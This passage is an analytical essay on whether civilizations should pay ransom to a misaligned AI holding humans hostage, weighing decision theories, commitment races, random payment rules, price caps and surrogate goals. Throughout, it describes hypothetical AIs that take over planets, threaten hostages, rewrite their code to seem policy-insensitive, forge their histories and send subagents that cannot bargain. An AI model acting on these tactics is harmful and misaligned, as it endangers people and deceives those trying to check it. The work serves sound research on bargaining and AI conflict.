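A payer's incentives can change in the same way. It may want to commit to refusing before anyone takes hostages, but prefer to pay afterwards. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni accepts that it might be reasonable to convince oneself beforehand that updatelessness is rational, but denies that this makes it rational later. He also warns that the practical reason for convincing oneself is sometimes missing. For example, people appeal to updatelessness in anthropics, the study of how to reason from one's existence as an observer, even when no earlier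 self existed who could have wanted to bind the later one.

Something similar could happen in the hostage problem. If a message takes 100 million years to arrive, the AI may have taken its hostages before the payer's civilization existed. Unless the AI predicted both the rise of such a civilization and its policy, no commitment by the payer could have deterred it.

DiGiovanni and Schwarz reach similar conclusions from different theories. Schwarz defends CDT, while *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* sets out the view DiGiovanni favours, a form of evidential decision theory in which an agent takes into account everything it has learned. Schwarz does accept some norms that connect one time with another. *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (Schwarz 2025) argues that there are compelling norms for how rational beliefs change, although these apply to beliefs and not choices.

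The difference between CDT and EDT hardly matters when the payer meets the AI and hands over a ransom, because paying both causes the release and is evidence of it. The difference matters more for acausal payments, which a CDT payer has no reason to make. An EDT payer might make them if it saw its decision to pay as evidence that the AI had foreseen the payment and spared the humans.

### Threateners that a policy would have deterred

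Schwarz would pay even though the blackmailer in his example is an extremely reliable predictor. His argument therefore also supports paying threateners that respond to policies, whereas UDT and FDT recommend refusing them if they predict well enough.

Suppose 100 civilizations always pay and another 100 always refuse. A policy-sensitive AI that predicts their policies with 95 percent accuracy takes hostages from 95 of the payers and five of the refusers. The payers lose 950 in total and the refusers lose 500, but each targeted refuser loses 100, while each targeted payer loses 10. A policy-insensitive AI takes hostages from all 200 civilizations.

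| Threatener | Civilization's policy | Hostage-takings per 100 civilizations | Average loss across all 100 | Loss for each civilization with people captive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-sensitive | Pay | 95 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Policy-sensitive | Refuse | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Policy-insensitive | Pay | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Policy-insensitive | Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

FDT's defenders judge a policy by its average result across all the civilizations. A comment on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* claims that a trivial expected-value calculation shows that "winning agents do not succumb to blackmail". Schwarz concedes that, among purely selfish agents, those who follow FDT often do better on average than those who follow CDT. He thinks a better test is how well a theory does across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them, but admits he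 cannot prove this. DiGiovanni argues that nobody can choose a decision theory just by asking which performs best, because people disagree about what counts as performing better. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse in which neither side will give up its intuitions.

A payer facing a policy-insensitive AI does not need to resolve this disagreement, because paying does better on both measures. Against a policy-sensitive AI, whether paying is better depends on which measure is used. A civilization known to follow Schwarz's advice would give such AIs a reason to target it. Schwarz also assumes that the victim will never face a similar situation again. Without that assumption, even a CDT payer has to count any later threats that its payment would cause.

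Schwarz suggests deterring blackmailers by changing what the agent wants. A CDT agent with enough pride would prefer ruin to giving in, and blackmailers who knew this would leave it alone. In the standard example, the agent would have to value not giving in at more than 90, the difference between losing 100 and losing 10. But the same pride would make it refuse an AI that doesn't respond to policies, so the hostages would die and the refusal would deter no one. To avoid this, the agent would have to take pride only in refusing threateners that do respond to policies.

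### When the same AI demands more

Schwarz's victim pays once, but an AI could keep the hostages after the first payment and ask for more. Suppose that after each payment the AI makes another demand with probability r, and otherwise releases the hostages for good. A payer that meets every demand can expect to make 1/(1 − r) payments, at a total cost of 10/(1 − r). This comes to 20 if r is one half and 50 if r is 80 percent. The expected cost exceeds the 100 that the hostages are worth only if r is above 90 percent, in which case the payer should refuse the first demand.

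A payer that plans to refuse any second demand has the same threshold. It loses 10 now and has a chance r of losing the hostages later, so its expected loss is 10 + 100r, which is less than 100 if r is below 90 percent. The CDT payer that spent 100 over ten rounds could have avoided that loss by estimating, before each payment, how likely the AI was to come back.

A threatener that is insensitive to policies can also become partly sensitive to them if it can make repeat demands. An AI might take hostages without thinking of ransom and then make a second demand because the first succeeded. A policy of paying once and refusing afterwards might prevent the second demand, even though no policy could have prevented the first. UDT and FDT could both recommend that policy, provided the AI knew about it or could predict it.

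The payer would still need to get something lasting for its one payment. Releasing the hostages may not be enough, since an AI that has scanned their brains could release them and then threaten copies made from the scans. Matolcsi's proposal deals with this by requiring the AI to change its own code before it receives anything. The simulators would use their own superintelligent AIs to check that neither this AI nor its successors will ever harm the humans on Earth. Matolcsi says the change may be hard, because the AI basically has to solve the alignment problem for itself, and he would let it take as long as it needs.

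Simulators can inspect the AI because they are running it, but a civilization that meets an AI in space can do so only if the AI lets it. The civilization may also never be sure that no copies of the hostages exist elsewhere. It would have to estimate r from what it could observe.

### What the AI does with the ransom

A ransom can do harm even if the AI never makes another demand. If the AI would use the resources in ways that harm the payer by a further H, paying is better only when 10 + H is less than 100, that is, when H is below 90.

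The AI might spend the ransom on taking more hostages. In the standard example, taking and holding a group costs the AI 4, so a ransom of 10 pays for two more groups and leaves 2 over. If the payer ransoms both groups, the AI has 22, enough to take five more. It would therefore be very bad to pay an AI that could not otherwise afford to take hostages, even if it had taken its first group for reasons unrelated to ransom.

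An AI that already controls a large territory probably has enough resources to take hostages. If its territory is about as large as the payer's, even a payment of one ten-millionth of the payer's resources, which Matolcsi thinks a civilization could raise, would add very little to what it can do. But if an AI has only one planet, a gift of ten more would increase its resources elevenfold.

The payer can reduce the danger by choosing what it hands over. If the AI wants paperclips, the payer could give it finished paperclips instead of planets or spacecraft. This would work only if the AI valued the paperclips for themselves and had little use for them as metal. The payer could also set conditions on how the AI uses the ransom, such as Matolcsi's ban on torture.

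Matolcsi also considers AIs whose goals are bad in themselves. He would not mind paying an AI that wanted to fill space with rats on heroin, and would treat it much like one that wanted paperclips. But training on human data might leave an AI with strong preferences about people or other sentient beings, and giving such an AI ten planets could be a moral atrocity. He suggests finding a substitute that both sides can accept. If an AI loved fox-hunting, he would give it 30 planets instead of ten, provided it hunted only robot foxes that cannot feel. The AI would find them less authentic but would still enjoy the hunt. In the standard example, tripling the ransom to 30 would still leave the payer 70 better off than refusing.

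There may be no substitute that would satisfy some AIs. Matolcsi accepts that an AI that expected never to get what it wanted by cooperating might destroy the Earth. If the only ransom that would satisfy an AI did harm that the payer valued at more than 90, the payer would do better to refuse, even if the AI was policy-insensitive and would keep its word.

Even if the ransom is used harmlessly, the payer loses resources it could have used itself. Matolcsi says that his exchange of several planets for one is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being and could fill the extra planets with happy lives. He supports it because he gives weight to common-sense morality and does not want his friends and their children killed. A total utilitarian might value the lives that the ransom could support more than the hostages' lives. R would then be greater than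 V, and neither argument would give that payer a reason to pay.

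## The case for refusing

Defenders of refusal argue that an AI can deliberately become indifferent to policies, whereas those who favor paying assume that this indifference is fixed. If payers refuse all threateners except those that ignore policies, an AI can profit by becoming one, so the exception creates more of them.

### Becoming insensitive on purpose

In the standard example, a policy-sensitive AI can get nothing from a payer that makes this exception, so it takes no hostages. Suppose the AI can rewrite its own code so that it takes hostages from anyone it meets, demands 10 for them and kills them if nobody pays. The payer now has to treat the AI as policy-insensitive and pays, so the AI gains 6 from each group of hostages. The rewrite is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 6 times the number of groups the AI expects to ransom, though nobody seems to have published this calculation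 for a hostage-holding AI.

The LessWrong commenter who brought up the boulder and the charging animal noticed the same problem, writing that agents would have an incentive to look like part of nature or never to model others in any detail. Not modelling others is easier, because an AI that could find out which civilizations pay only has to choose not to find out. It would then take hostages without knowing which civilizations pay, and would expect to profit if it thought that more than 5/11 of them pay threateners that know nothing about their policies.

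Another participant gave the example of an agent dividing $10 with a rock that has "$9" painted on it. The rock's demand can't change, so an agent that accepts anything better than nothing takes the remaining $1. Anyone who expected to meet such agents would therefore want to be like the rock, with a fixed demand for $9.

### Sending someone who cannot bargain

Without changing itself, an AI could build a second AI to take the hostages, or send a messenger with no authority to alter the demand. One commenter compared this to customer service staff whose main job is to send aggrieved customers away with nothing and never pass the call to a manager.

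Advanced AIs might make credible commitments by deploying subagents that must follow auditable instructions, according to *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs. A payer could read such a subagent's instructions and confirm that it will kill the hostages unless it receives 10. But the payer could also send a negotiator that cannot pay. The agenda warns that such commitments may lock several parties into incompatible demands, and in this case the hostages would die.

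A participant in the LessWrong discussion replied that the relevant agent is whoever sent the rock. Someone who turns into a rock for a single interaction and afterwards enjoys the proceeds as an agent has been an agent all along. A refusal policy that the sender knows about can therefore deter them from sending the rock, even though nothing can influence the rock once it has been sent.

The same reasoning covers an AI that rewrites itself. The new version wants the same things as the old one, so the old version benefits from any ransom the new one collects. The participant also imagined an agent that wants only to make its victim lose something and permanently disables itself to cause that loss. Unless somebody else sent it, the victim can only treat it as a hostile part of nature.

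### Boulders that somebody made

The original post turned this into a rule that LDT agents may swerve for natural boulders but not for boulders that somebody created to influence them. Turning into a boulder because some agents will probably swerve counts as a threat, even if the threatener never tried to predict LDT agents specifically. An AI that rewrote itself on a general guess that civilizations pay ransoms would therefore get nothing from an LDT agent, even one it had never heard of. The post adds that an agent can simply not use a way of making decisions that encourages others to become boulders.

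Under this rule, a payer has to consider a threatener's history as well as its behaviour. Two AIs might both ignore policies and release their hostages when paid. The payer should pay the one that captured people for reasons other than ransom, but refuse the one that made itself indifferent to policies in the hope of being paid.

An AI that learned to make demands during training is harder to classify, and the author did not discuss this case. Nobody designed the habit to extract ransoms, but the AI has it because other parties gave in. If those parties decided the same way the payer does, the payer's way of deciding helped produce the habit, and the reasoning behind the rule favours refusal. If they were simple programs with nothing in common with the payer, the habit is more like a natural boulder.

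Soares considers a similar difficulty in a forum post about whether decision theory would lead a misaligned AI to treat humans well. In the post, the humans make the threat. They plan to run many copies of the AI in the few worlds where humanity survives, and to give the copies low rewards unless the AI hands over half the resources within reach. Soares expects the AI to ignore the threat. The humans justify it by saying it might work, so they have no reason to carry it out against an AI they know will refuse.

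The humans might insist that they would carry out the threat anyway. Soares answers that if this persuaded the AI, others would damage their own minds and hide the traces to seem just as stubborn. He is less certain about creatures that evolved to be vindictive, though he points out that others could claim to have evolved that way too. He concedes that an LDT agent would give in if doing so gave no other agent it could plausibly meet a reason to disable its own reasoning and hide the fact, but his "pretty-strong guess" is that the real world is not like that. A payer that agreed with him would refuse even an AI that appeared to have taken its hostages by accident, unless the payer could check the AI's history.

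### Refusing without a prior commitment

DiGiovanni objected to updatelessness because sometimes no earlier self existed who could have wanted to bind the later one. A civilization that arose after the AI took its hostages seems to be in this position. But Soares does not think refusal depends on an earlier commitment. In an exchange with Greenblatt about acausal deals, he called it a common misconception that LDT has something to do with making commitments.

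He explained this with Parfit's hitchhiker. When the hitchhiker stands at the cash machine and imagines not paying the driver, he imagines dying in the desert, so he pays. He doesn't need a promise to do this, only the right view of what would have happened if he had chosen differently. The target in Mechanical Blackmail can reason the same way even after receiving the letter, because when she imagines refusing, she imagines that no letter came.

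These counterfactuals favour refusal only when the threat depends on the target's choice. In Soares's variation on Newcomb's problem, a being called Omicron puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another without considering what the agent will do, so an LDT agent takes both. In the standard problem, taking one box is worthwhile even if the predictor's accuracy is only slightly above 50.05 percent, but the predictor's action must depend at least minimally on the agent's choice.

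An AI that is truly insensitive to the payer's policy resembles Omicron. When the payer considers refusing, it has to assume that the AI has still taken the hostages and will kill them. Under the right counterfactuals, paying is therefore better, unless the payer's response to this AI is connected with what other AIs do.

Such connections can change what an LDT agent should do. Soares says that in a prisoner's dilemma, an LDT agent would defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it if the rock were the only opponent in the world. But suppose 10 percent of its opponents are rocks, and the other 90 percent cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with a rock. The LDT agent then cooperates with the rocks too. Similarly, a payer might refuse to pay an AI that is insensitive by accident, because other AIs respond to how the payer treats such cases.

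The standard example shows how strong this connection would have to be. Suppose a payer that makes the exception will face 100 AIs that it cannot tell apart. Some are insensitive by accident, and the others made themselves insensitive because of the exception and would not have threatened the payer without it. Paying all of them costs 1,000. Refusing costs 500 if five are insensitive by accident and 2,000 if 20 are. Refusing is therefore better only if more than nine in ten made themselves insensitive because of the exception, which is the same break-even point as before.

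### Threateners can commit too

This calculation assumes that an AI considering a rewrite would give up the idea if it expected the payer to refuse. A commenter on the boulder post, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, questioned that assumption. Targets want to refuse no matter what threateners do, so that threateners will adapt and leave them alone. Threateners have the same incentive to make threats no matter what targets do, so that targets will adapt and pay. The commenter thought that, at least at first glance, the two sides face the same decision.

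With the figures of the standard example, the choices look like this:

| | The payer refuses everyone | The payer pays only AIs that have committed themselves |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI takes hostages only if it expects payment** | It stays at home. AI 0, payer 0 | It stays at home. AI 0, payer 0 |
| **The AI commits itself to taking hostages regardless** | The hostages die. AI −5, payer −100 | The payer ransoms them. AI +6, payer −10 |

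An AI does best not to commit itself if it is certain the payer will refuse, but a payer that is certain the AI has already committed itself does best to pay. If neither can see what the other has done, the AI commits itself when it thinks the chance of payment is above 5/11, and the worst outcome occurs if the payer then refuses.

The commenter also gave an example of a target that refuses more often when the threatener predicted its response accurately, and less often when the threatener predicted badly or not at all. This strategy is almost the same as making an exception for threateners that don't respond to policies, and it gives threateners a reason to stop predicting how targets will respond.

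DiGiovanni raises the same objection in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) when discussing a policy of making fair demands and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. People who recommend this policy often assume that the other side will choose whatever response is best for it. DiGiovanni points out that these people do not choose their own policy that way, because they do not want others to exploit them, and that the other side may reason the same way.

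The policy could also succeed if nearly all capable agents adopted it through the same reasoning, but DiGiovanni doubts that they would. Two AIs might accept the same decision theory but describe the problem differently, or notice different evidence about each other. Which bargaining methods work also depends on the opponent, so AIs with different past opponents might learn different methods.

### Commitment races

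If both sides can commit, each wants to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes agents that care only about the consequences of their actions as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they worry enough about their reputation. His model is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both throw theirs out, they crash.

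For Kokotajlo, which side commits "first" depends on what each side knows when it commits, not on the date. An agent adapts to the commitments it has learned about by the time it decides, so an AI could win the race against a civilization that adopted its refusal policy a million years earlier, as long as the AI committed before learning of the policy.

The race rewards agents for committing while they still know very little. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish bullies heavily. Their formulas for a fair bargain differ slightly, so each sees bullying in some demands that the other considers reasonable. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war. A payer that hastily bound itself to refuse all threats might make a similar mistake, such as treating an honest offer to sell it some humans as extortion.

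Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo argues that they may be more common among AIs. He says an AI could make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, and others would find that commitment easier to believe than a human's. Some AIs would also be harder to retaliate against, or might not believe that other powerful agents would bully them if they showed weakness. He holds these claims weakly. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to commit himself.

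In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) argues that updatelessness does not end the race to commit first, even though an updateless agent does not need to announce a commitment before its opponent does. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that Soto made updateless agents sound afraid of information. Yudkowsky thinks they can learn anything safely, because they react to each discovery as their past selves would have wanted.

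Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn anything, but replied that it is difficult to decide in advance which actions should depend on what they learn. A payer that lets its response depend on whether an AI has committed itself can save some hostages, but other AIs may exploit that dependence. Whether the payer should do this depends on its prior beliefs about the AIs it will meet, so updateless agents with different priors may adopt policies that clash. DiGiovanni likewise says that two such agents are again playing Chicken with simultaneous moves, where each is more willing to dare the more it expects the other to swerve.

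Another commenter on Soto's post described how the reasoning becomes circular. If a player's opponents swerve for HawkBot, a program that never swerves, the player should become HawkBot. If the opponents expect the player to swerve for HawkBot, they will become HawkBot, so the player should not swerve. But a player who refuses to swerve even for HawkBot is basically HawkBot already, and two HawkBots crash.

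### What could favour one side

The commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk suggested that targets might benefit from cooperating. The commenter did not explain how, but in the standard example, civilizations that refuse together could keep an AI that cannot see individual policies from estimating the chance of payment at more than 5/11. Each member that faced a demand would have to resist the temptation to save its own hostages by paying 10 and leave the others to maintain the deterrent.

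The commenter also thought that some differences between the sides might favour threateners. One could be how much each side stands to lose. In the standard example, an AI that commits itself risks losing 5 for a chance to gain 6. A payer that refuses to pay such an AI saves a ransom of 10 but loses hostages worth 100.

Superintelligent agents might be clever enough to avoid these conflicts, a view Soto roughly attributes to Yudkowsky. Soto replies that some tasks become harder as the agents become more capable. For example, greater intelligence makes it easier for an AI to beat a human at Go, but not a copy of itself. More intelligent agents would find better ways to cheat as well as to cooperate. DiGiovanni is more hopeful. He expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because a wider range of agents will accept fair demands than aggressive ones, but he thinks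 the usual arguments for this are overconfident.

Another forum commenter argued that no abstract proof could show that targets can always protect themselves, because the same proof with the roles swapped would show that threateners always win. The commenter guessed, with little confidence, that two equally advanced agents would compromise. If only one of them could blackmail the other, it would make half the threats available to it, and its victim would give in every time. The commenter disliked this conclusion but saw no way to avoid it.

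A more constructive suggestion is to reward good behaviour. If Alice gives way whenever she sees that Bob never will, Bob does best by never giving way and making that obvious. Alice could instead give Bob his best outcome only when she can see that he does his part in an arrangement she thinks is good for everyone. A payer could do this by refusing to pay AIs that commit themselves to threats and trading generously with those that leave humans unharmed. In the standard example, an AI that expected refusal would be satisfied with almost any profit from trade, while an AI that was sure of a ransom would want more than 6.

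The Center on Long-Term Risk is also looking for safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. These changes could make a clash between commitments less destructive without preventing it. But the Center acknowledges in its agenda summary that AIs might not adopt them, and might lock in commitments that rule them out.

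### The hostages that refusal abandons

Even if refusing to pay deters every AI that could have made itself insensitive to policies, it does not help people held hostage by AIs that are insensitive by accident. Those who defend refusing only the AIs that made themselves insensitive would pay an accidental one if they could be sure of its history. If they cannot be sure, they have to refuse it too and let its hostages die, along with the hostages of AIs that only pretend to be insensitive by accident.

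Their deaths could still do some good if other AIs heard about them and became more convinced that the payer never gives in. But an AI in a distant galaxy may never hear about them. If it predicts the payer's behavior instead, it will respond to the payer's general way of deciding, and the deaths won't affect what it does.

If the symmetry objection holds, the payer loses even more by refusing. Suppose that five of the 100 AIs in the earlier calculation are insensitive by accident, and that the other 95 would all make themselves insensitive if the payer made an exception. If refusing deters all 95, the payer loses 500, compared with 1,000 for paying everyone. But if only six of the 95 commit themselves anyway, wrongly expecting the payer to give in, the payer loses 11 groups of hostages, a loss of 1,100, and would have done better to pay.

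## The case for paying only under limits

An AI that weighs its prospects takes hostages only if it expects to gain, so a payer can pay some ransoms and still deter it, as long as the AI expects to lose on average. The payer could pay only AIs with an innocent history, pay only some of the time, or pay only small ransoms. It could also try to make refused threats end in something harmless. Most of these ideas come from work on other bargaining problems, so the calculations for hostages below are reconstructions. They again use the standard example, with hostages worth 100, a ransom of 10, and costs to the AI of 4 for taking hostages and 1 for killing them.

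### Checking where the insensitivity came from

Under an origin test, the payer pays only AIs whose insensitivity to policies had nothing to do with payers, just as LDT agents swerve for natural boulders. To apply the test, the payer would have to know why the AI took the humans and whether an earlier version of it, or another agent, designed it to ignore policies. If the AI learned to make demands in training, the payer would also have to know whose concessions rewarded it for doing so.

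The test is easiest to apply inside a simulation. In Matolcsi's proposal, the payer could read the young AI's history from the beginning and withhold the ten planets if the AI had rewritten itself in the hope of a reward. The payer cannot inspect the AI outside the simulation, whose hostages it wants to save. But if that AI cannot tell whether its world is real, it has to allow that someone may be reading its history too.

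Without simulations, the payer has to guess which distant AIs exist and what they want, a problem Soares raised in his exchange with Matolcsi. A surviving civilization could imagine a vast number of plausible AIs without knowing which had destroyed their makers, so it would have to spread its offers thinly over all of them. Soares compared this to guessing the positions of gas particles that were once squeezed into the corner of a chamber. Plausible arrangements are easy to produce, but very few of them would return to the corner if physics ran backwards. He concluded that the amount a civilization can pay for one particular planet falls exponentially with the number of bits of information it lacks. If it lacks ten bits, it has to divide a ransom of 10 among 1,024 equally likely candidates, and each gets less than 0.01.

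Matolcsi answered that simulators do not need to know which AIs are real. He imagined a universe with only two AIs, a simulated one that wants paperclips and a real one that wants corkscrews. Neither knows which one it is, and both face his usual bargain of one planet for ten. Matolcsi expects both to give up the planet, even though the simulators never modelled an AI that wants corkscrews.

Soares replied that an AI should think its world much more likely to be real, because the simulators could run only a tiny fraction of the worlds they might choose from. Matolcsi thought the AI would be just as unsure as the simulators about which worlds physics produces, so the uncertainties would cancel out. If half of all civilizations align their AI, and each of these runs two simulations of a takeover, an AI that has just taken over should think it two-thirds likely that it is in a simulation. Soares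 later withdrew his argument, but Matolcsi's answer works because the simulators reward an AI they can examine. A payer that makes paperclips for an AI it has only predicted has no AI to examine, so it has to predict the AI's history as well as its response.

A payer that meets the AI in space can ask to see its records, but the AI may have forged them. Because no message can travel faster than light, a payer that can establish when the AI captured the humans may be able to show that the AI had not yet heard of the payer. The AI might still have predicted that payers exist, or guessed that most civilizations pay.

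The test does not have to be perfect. An AI that made itself insensitive again breaks even at a 5/11 chance of passing as an accidental case, so the test only has to expose about 55 percent of such AIs to make the rewrite unprofitable. But whenever an accidental case fails the test by mistake, its hostages die.

### Paying some of the time

For an AI that rewrote itself, an unreliable test is much like a lottery. The payer could use a lottery alone, and then it would not need to investigate anyone's history.

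Mikhail Samin recommends something similar in the LessWrong post that introduced the stone with "Threat" written on it. He takes his rule from a story by Yudkowsky in which children play the ultimatum game. One child proposes how to divide 12 sweets, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets any. Rejecting everything worse than 6:6 would encourage fair proposals, but the children would get nothing whenever they honestly disagreed about what was fair. Instead, they accept a 7:5 split with a probability just under 6/7. The proposer then expects slightly less than 7 × 6/7 = 6 sweets, so asking for 7 has no advantage. They accept an 8:4 split with a probability somewhat further below 6/8, so greedier proposals do even worse.

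A commenter proposed a simpler rule: accept an offer with a probability equal to the share offered. Samin agreed that this rule could not be exploited either, but said that Yudkowsky's wastes less. Under Yudkowsky's rule, someone offered 4 out of 10 would accept about 83 percent of the time instead of 40 percent, and someone offered 1 out of 10 would accept about 55 percent of the time instead of 10 percent.

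For hostages, the payer wants the highest probability of payment, p, that still leaves the AI without a profit. The AI expects to receive pR. It spends k on taking and holding the hostages, and with probability 1 − p it also spends c on killing them. Taking hostages is unprofitable when

pR < k + (1 − p)c,

which means that p must be below (k + c)/(R + c). In the standard example this is 5/11, or about 45 percent.

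If the payer pays 45 percent of the time, a policy-sensitive AI that knows this takes no hostages. A policy-insensitive AI takes them anyway, and the payer loses 10 with probability 0.45 and 100 with probability 0.55, or 59.5 on average. This is much better than losing 100 by always refusing, but much worse than losing 10 by always paying.

The permitted probability depends on how much the AI demands:

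| Ransom demanded | Highest chance of payment that leaves the AI no profit | Payer's average loss to a policy-insensitive AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 4 |
| 5 | 83% | 21 |
| 10 | 45% | 59 |
| 20 | 24% | 81 |
| 50 | 10% | 95 |

Samin's own examples look more favourable because refusal hurts the threatener badly in them. In his version of Chicken, a driver who never swerves gets 5 if the other driver swerves, but both lose 100 if they crash. If the other driver swerves 97 percent of the time, the stubborn driver averages 1.85, less than the 2 he could have got by agreeing to toss a coin. An AI hostage-taker loses only 5 in all when the payer refuses, so the payer has to refuse much more often. If credible retaliation raised the AI's loss from killing the hostages from 1 to 10, the payer could pay more often, up to 70 percent of the time.

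The bound on p falls quickly as hostages become easier to hold. For an AI that already rules the humans' planet, k would be close to zero, and if k is zero, p must be below 1/11. If the AI demands a hundred times what it would lose by taking and killing the hostages, the payer has to refuse about 99 times in 100, which is hardly different from always refusing.

The AI may also save resources by killing the hostages, which makes c negative. If it saves 1, the bound is (4 − 1)/(10 − 1), or one third. If it saves 3, the bound is one seventh. If it saves 4, it recovers everything it spent on taking the hostages, so any chance of a ransom makes taking them profitable. If it saves more than 4, it would gain by capturing and killing people even if it were certain the payer would refuse. The payer's policy could not deter it then, and refusing at random would only get hostages killed.

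The payer therefore needs to know the AI's costs. Samin advises a payer who knows nothing about a threatener's payoffs to refuse, and one who knows a little to give in only with a probability low enough to be sure of not encouraging the threat. A payer that thinks k could be 4 or 0 has to keep p below 1/11 to deter both kinds of AI, so it will let many hostages die whom it could safely have ransomed.

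### Repeated demands and broken lotteries

A random rule fails if the AI can ask again. One commenter on Samin's post imagined a proposer who begins by offering 1 out of 12, which the responder accepts with a probability just under 6/11. If she rejects it, the proposer offers 2, then 3, until she accepts an offer that is at best fair. A hostage-taker could also repeat its demand. If the payer runs a new lottery each time, with a 45 percent chance of paying, the AI has about a 70 percent chance of being paid within two demands and 83 percent within three.

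The commenter thought the responder could commit herself to ignoring any later offer that was still unfair. Someone replied that this would not be enough, because a proposer dividing $10 could demand $9, get it about half the time, and offer an even split after a refusal, for an average of $7. An AI could do the same by demanding 10 and then, if the payer refused, asking only for the 4 it had spent. If the payer accepted the second demand, the AI would gain 2.7 on average. To prevent this, the payer has to let one draw settle the matter permanently and, after a refusal, turn down even a reasonable price.

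The reply recommended rejecting every opening offer, explaining the rule, and making the draw only once the other side would concede no more. The commenter was not satisfied, because someone may return with a better offer for honest reasons, such as discovering that their alternatives are worse than they thought. Refusing to reopen negotiations would lose those deals, but reopening them invites tricks.

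The payer must also be able to keep to the result of the draw. When the result is not to pay, it can still save people worth 100 to it by paying 10. A CDT payer would do so, and an AI that foresaw this would treat payment as certain. A UDT payer could keep to the draw, just as it could keep to a policy of always refusing, but other AIs would find it harder to check that it had. A single payment would disprove a claim never to pay, but not a claim to pay 45 percent of the time, so other AIs would have to see the draw itself or a long record of past cases. The threatening AI must also be unable to predict the draw, or it will take hostages only when it knows the payer will pay.

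Another commenter asked how anyone could use such a rule in real life without being accused of gambling with lives. One answer was to be unpredictable without literally rolling dice, as states sometimes are in nuclear deterrence. Another was to publish statistics on past decisions.

If the AI holds many groups of hostages, the payer could use a quota instead of a lottery. If it ransoms four groups out of eleven, the AI receives 40, but it has spent 44 taking the hostages and spends 7 killing the other seven groups, so it loses 11. The payer no longer has to refuse a ransom because of an unlucky draw, but it has to choose which people to save.

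### A cap on the price

Another option is to cap payments. If the cap is 4, an AI that has to spend 4 on taking hostages cannot profit from doing so, and the payer can safely meet every demand up to that amount. A cap works well with an AI that already holds humans captive and will accept any offer that is better for it than killing them. If the AI loses 1 by sparing them, a cap anywhere between 1 and 4 would save them without giving other AIs a reason to capture anyone.

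There may be no such range, however. An AI that takes over a planet gains control of its humans with almost no extra effort, but sparing them might delay its expansion. The payer then has to compensate the AI for the delay, and anything it pays beyond that rewards the AI for having hostages. The cap must therefore be close to what the AI loses by sparing the humans, which the AI has an incentive to exaggerate.

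The payer could estimate this cost from physics, as Greenblatt and Matolcsi do, but Greenblatt's estimates are consistent with a delay of a month or of nearly a year, and the longer delay would cost about twelve times as much. A cap based on a month would be too low to save people whose captor would lose a year, while a captor that would lose only a month could keep about eleven-twelfths of a payment based on a year as profit.

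A cap also doesn't help the hostages of an AI that cannot lower its price. If habit makes the AI insist on 10, the payer has to refuse or go over the cap. The payer could combine a cap with random payment by always paying demands of up to 4 and paying larger ones with the probabilities in the table above.

### Giving the AI something harmless to threaten

Under all these limits, some hostages die when the payer refuses. A surrogate goal could prevent these deaths by changing what the AI threatens to do. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, Tobias Baumann published it and coined the name in 2017, and Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

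In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice expects Bob to threaten to kill her unless she gives him money. She changes her own goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still give him the money, but if she refuses and he carries out this threat, he makes a harmless sphere.

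A payer with such a goal would take a threat to make spheres as seriously as a threat to kill hostages. If the payer kept paying 45 percent of the time, the AI would have the same prospects as before, but refusing would no longer lead to any deaths. Against a policy-insensitive AI that switched to the harmless threat, the payer's average loss would fall from 59.5 to 4.5.

The substitute has to be about as bad for the AI as killing the hostages would be. If the AI simply released them after a refusal, it would lose 4 instead of 5, and taking hostages would become profitable at a 40 percent chance of payment instead of 5/11, or about 45 percent. The payer would then have to pay less often to deter it. If the AI also burned 1 unit of its own resources, the bound would stay at 5/11. Baumann warns that a surrogate goal will encourage threats if it makes them more attractive. If it makes them less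 attractive, threateners may punish the target for adopting it by attacking what the target originally cared about.

When carrying out either threat would leave the AI equally well off, though, it has no reason to prefer the harmless one. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* proposes making the harmless threat very slightly better for the threatener to carry out, or better by a larger margin if the threatener needs compensation for the risk that the target is bluffing. This is difficult when killing the hostages benefits the AI. If killing them saves it 3, a harmless substitute must also leave it 3 better off, and the payer would probably have to supply that amount.

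Baumann mentions several other difficulties. The AI might threaten the hostages and the surrogate goal together to increase the pressure. He suggests a goal with no upper limit, such as preventing ever larger spheres, so that a threatener can raise the stakes without involving the original goal. The AI also has to believe that the payer has the surrogate goal, but the payer has a reason to hide the goal after adopting it. The payer could convince the AI more easily by announcing the change beforehand or letting the AI inspect the payer's code. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that one side or the other will usually not know exactly how attractive the two kinds of threat are.

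If several civilizations care about the same humans, threatening the humans puts pressure on all of them, while threatening to make a sphere puts pressure only on those that have adopted the surrogate goal of preventing spheres. The civilizations would therefore need to coordinate their surrogate goals, which would be hard if they could not communicate.

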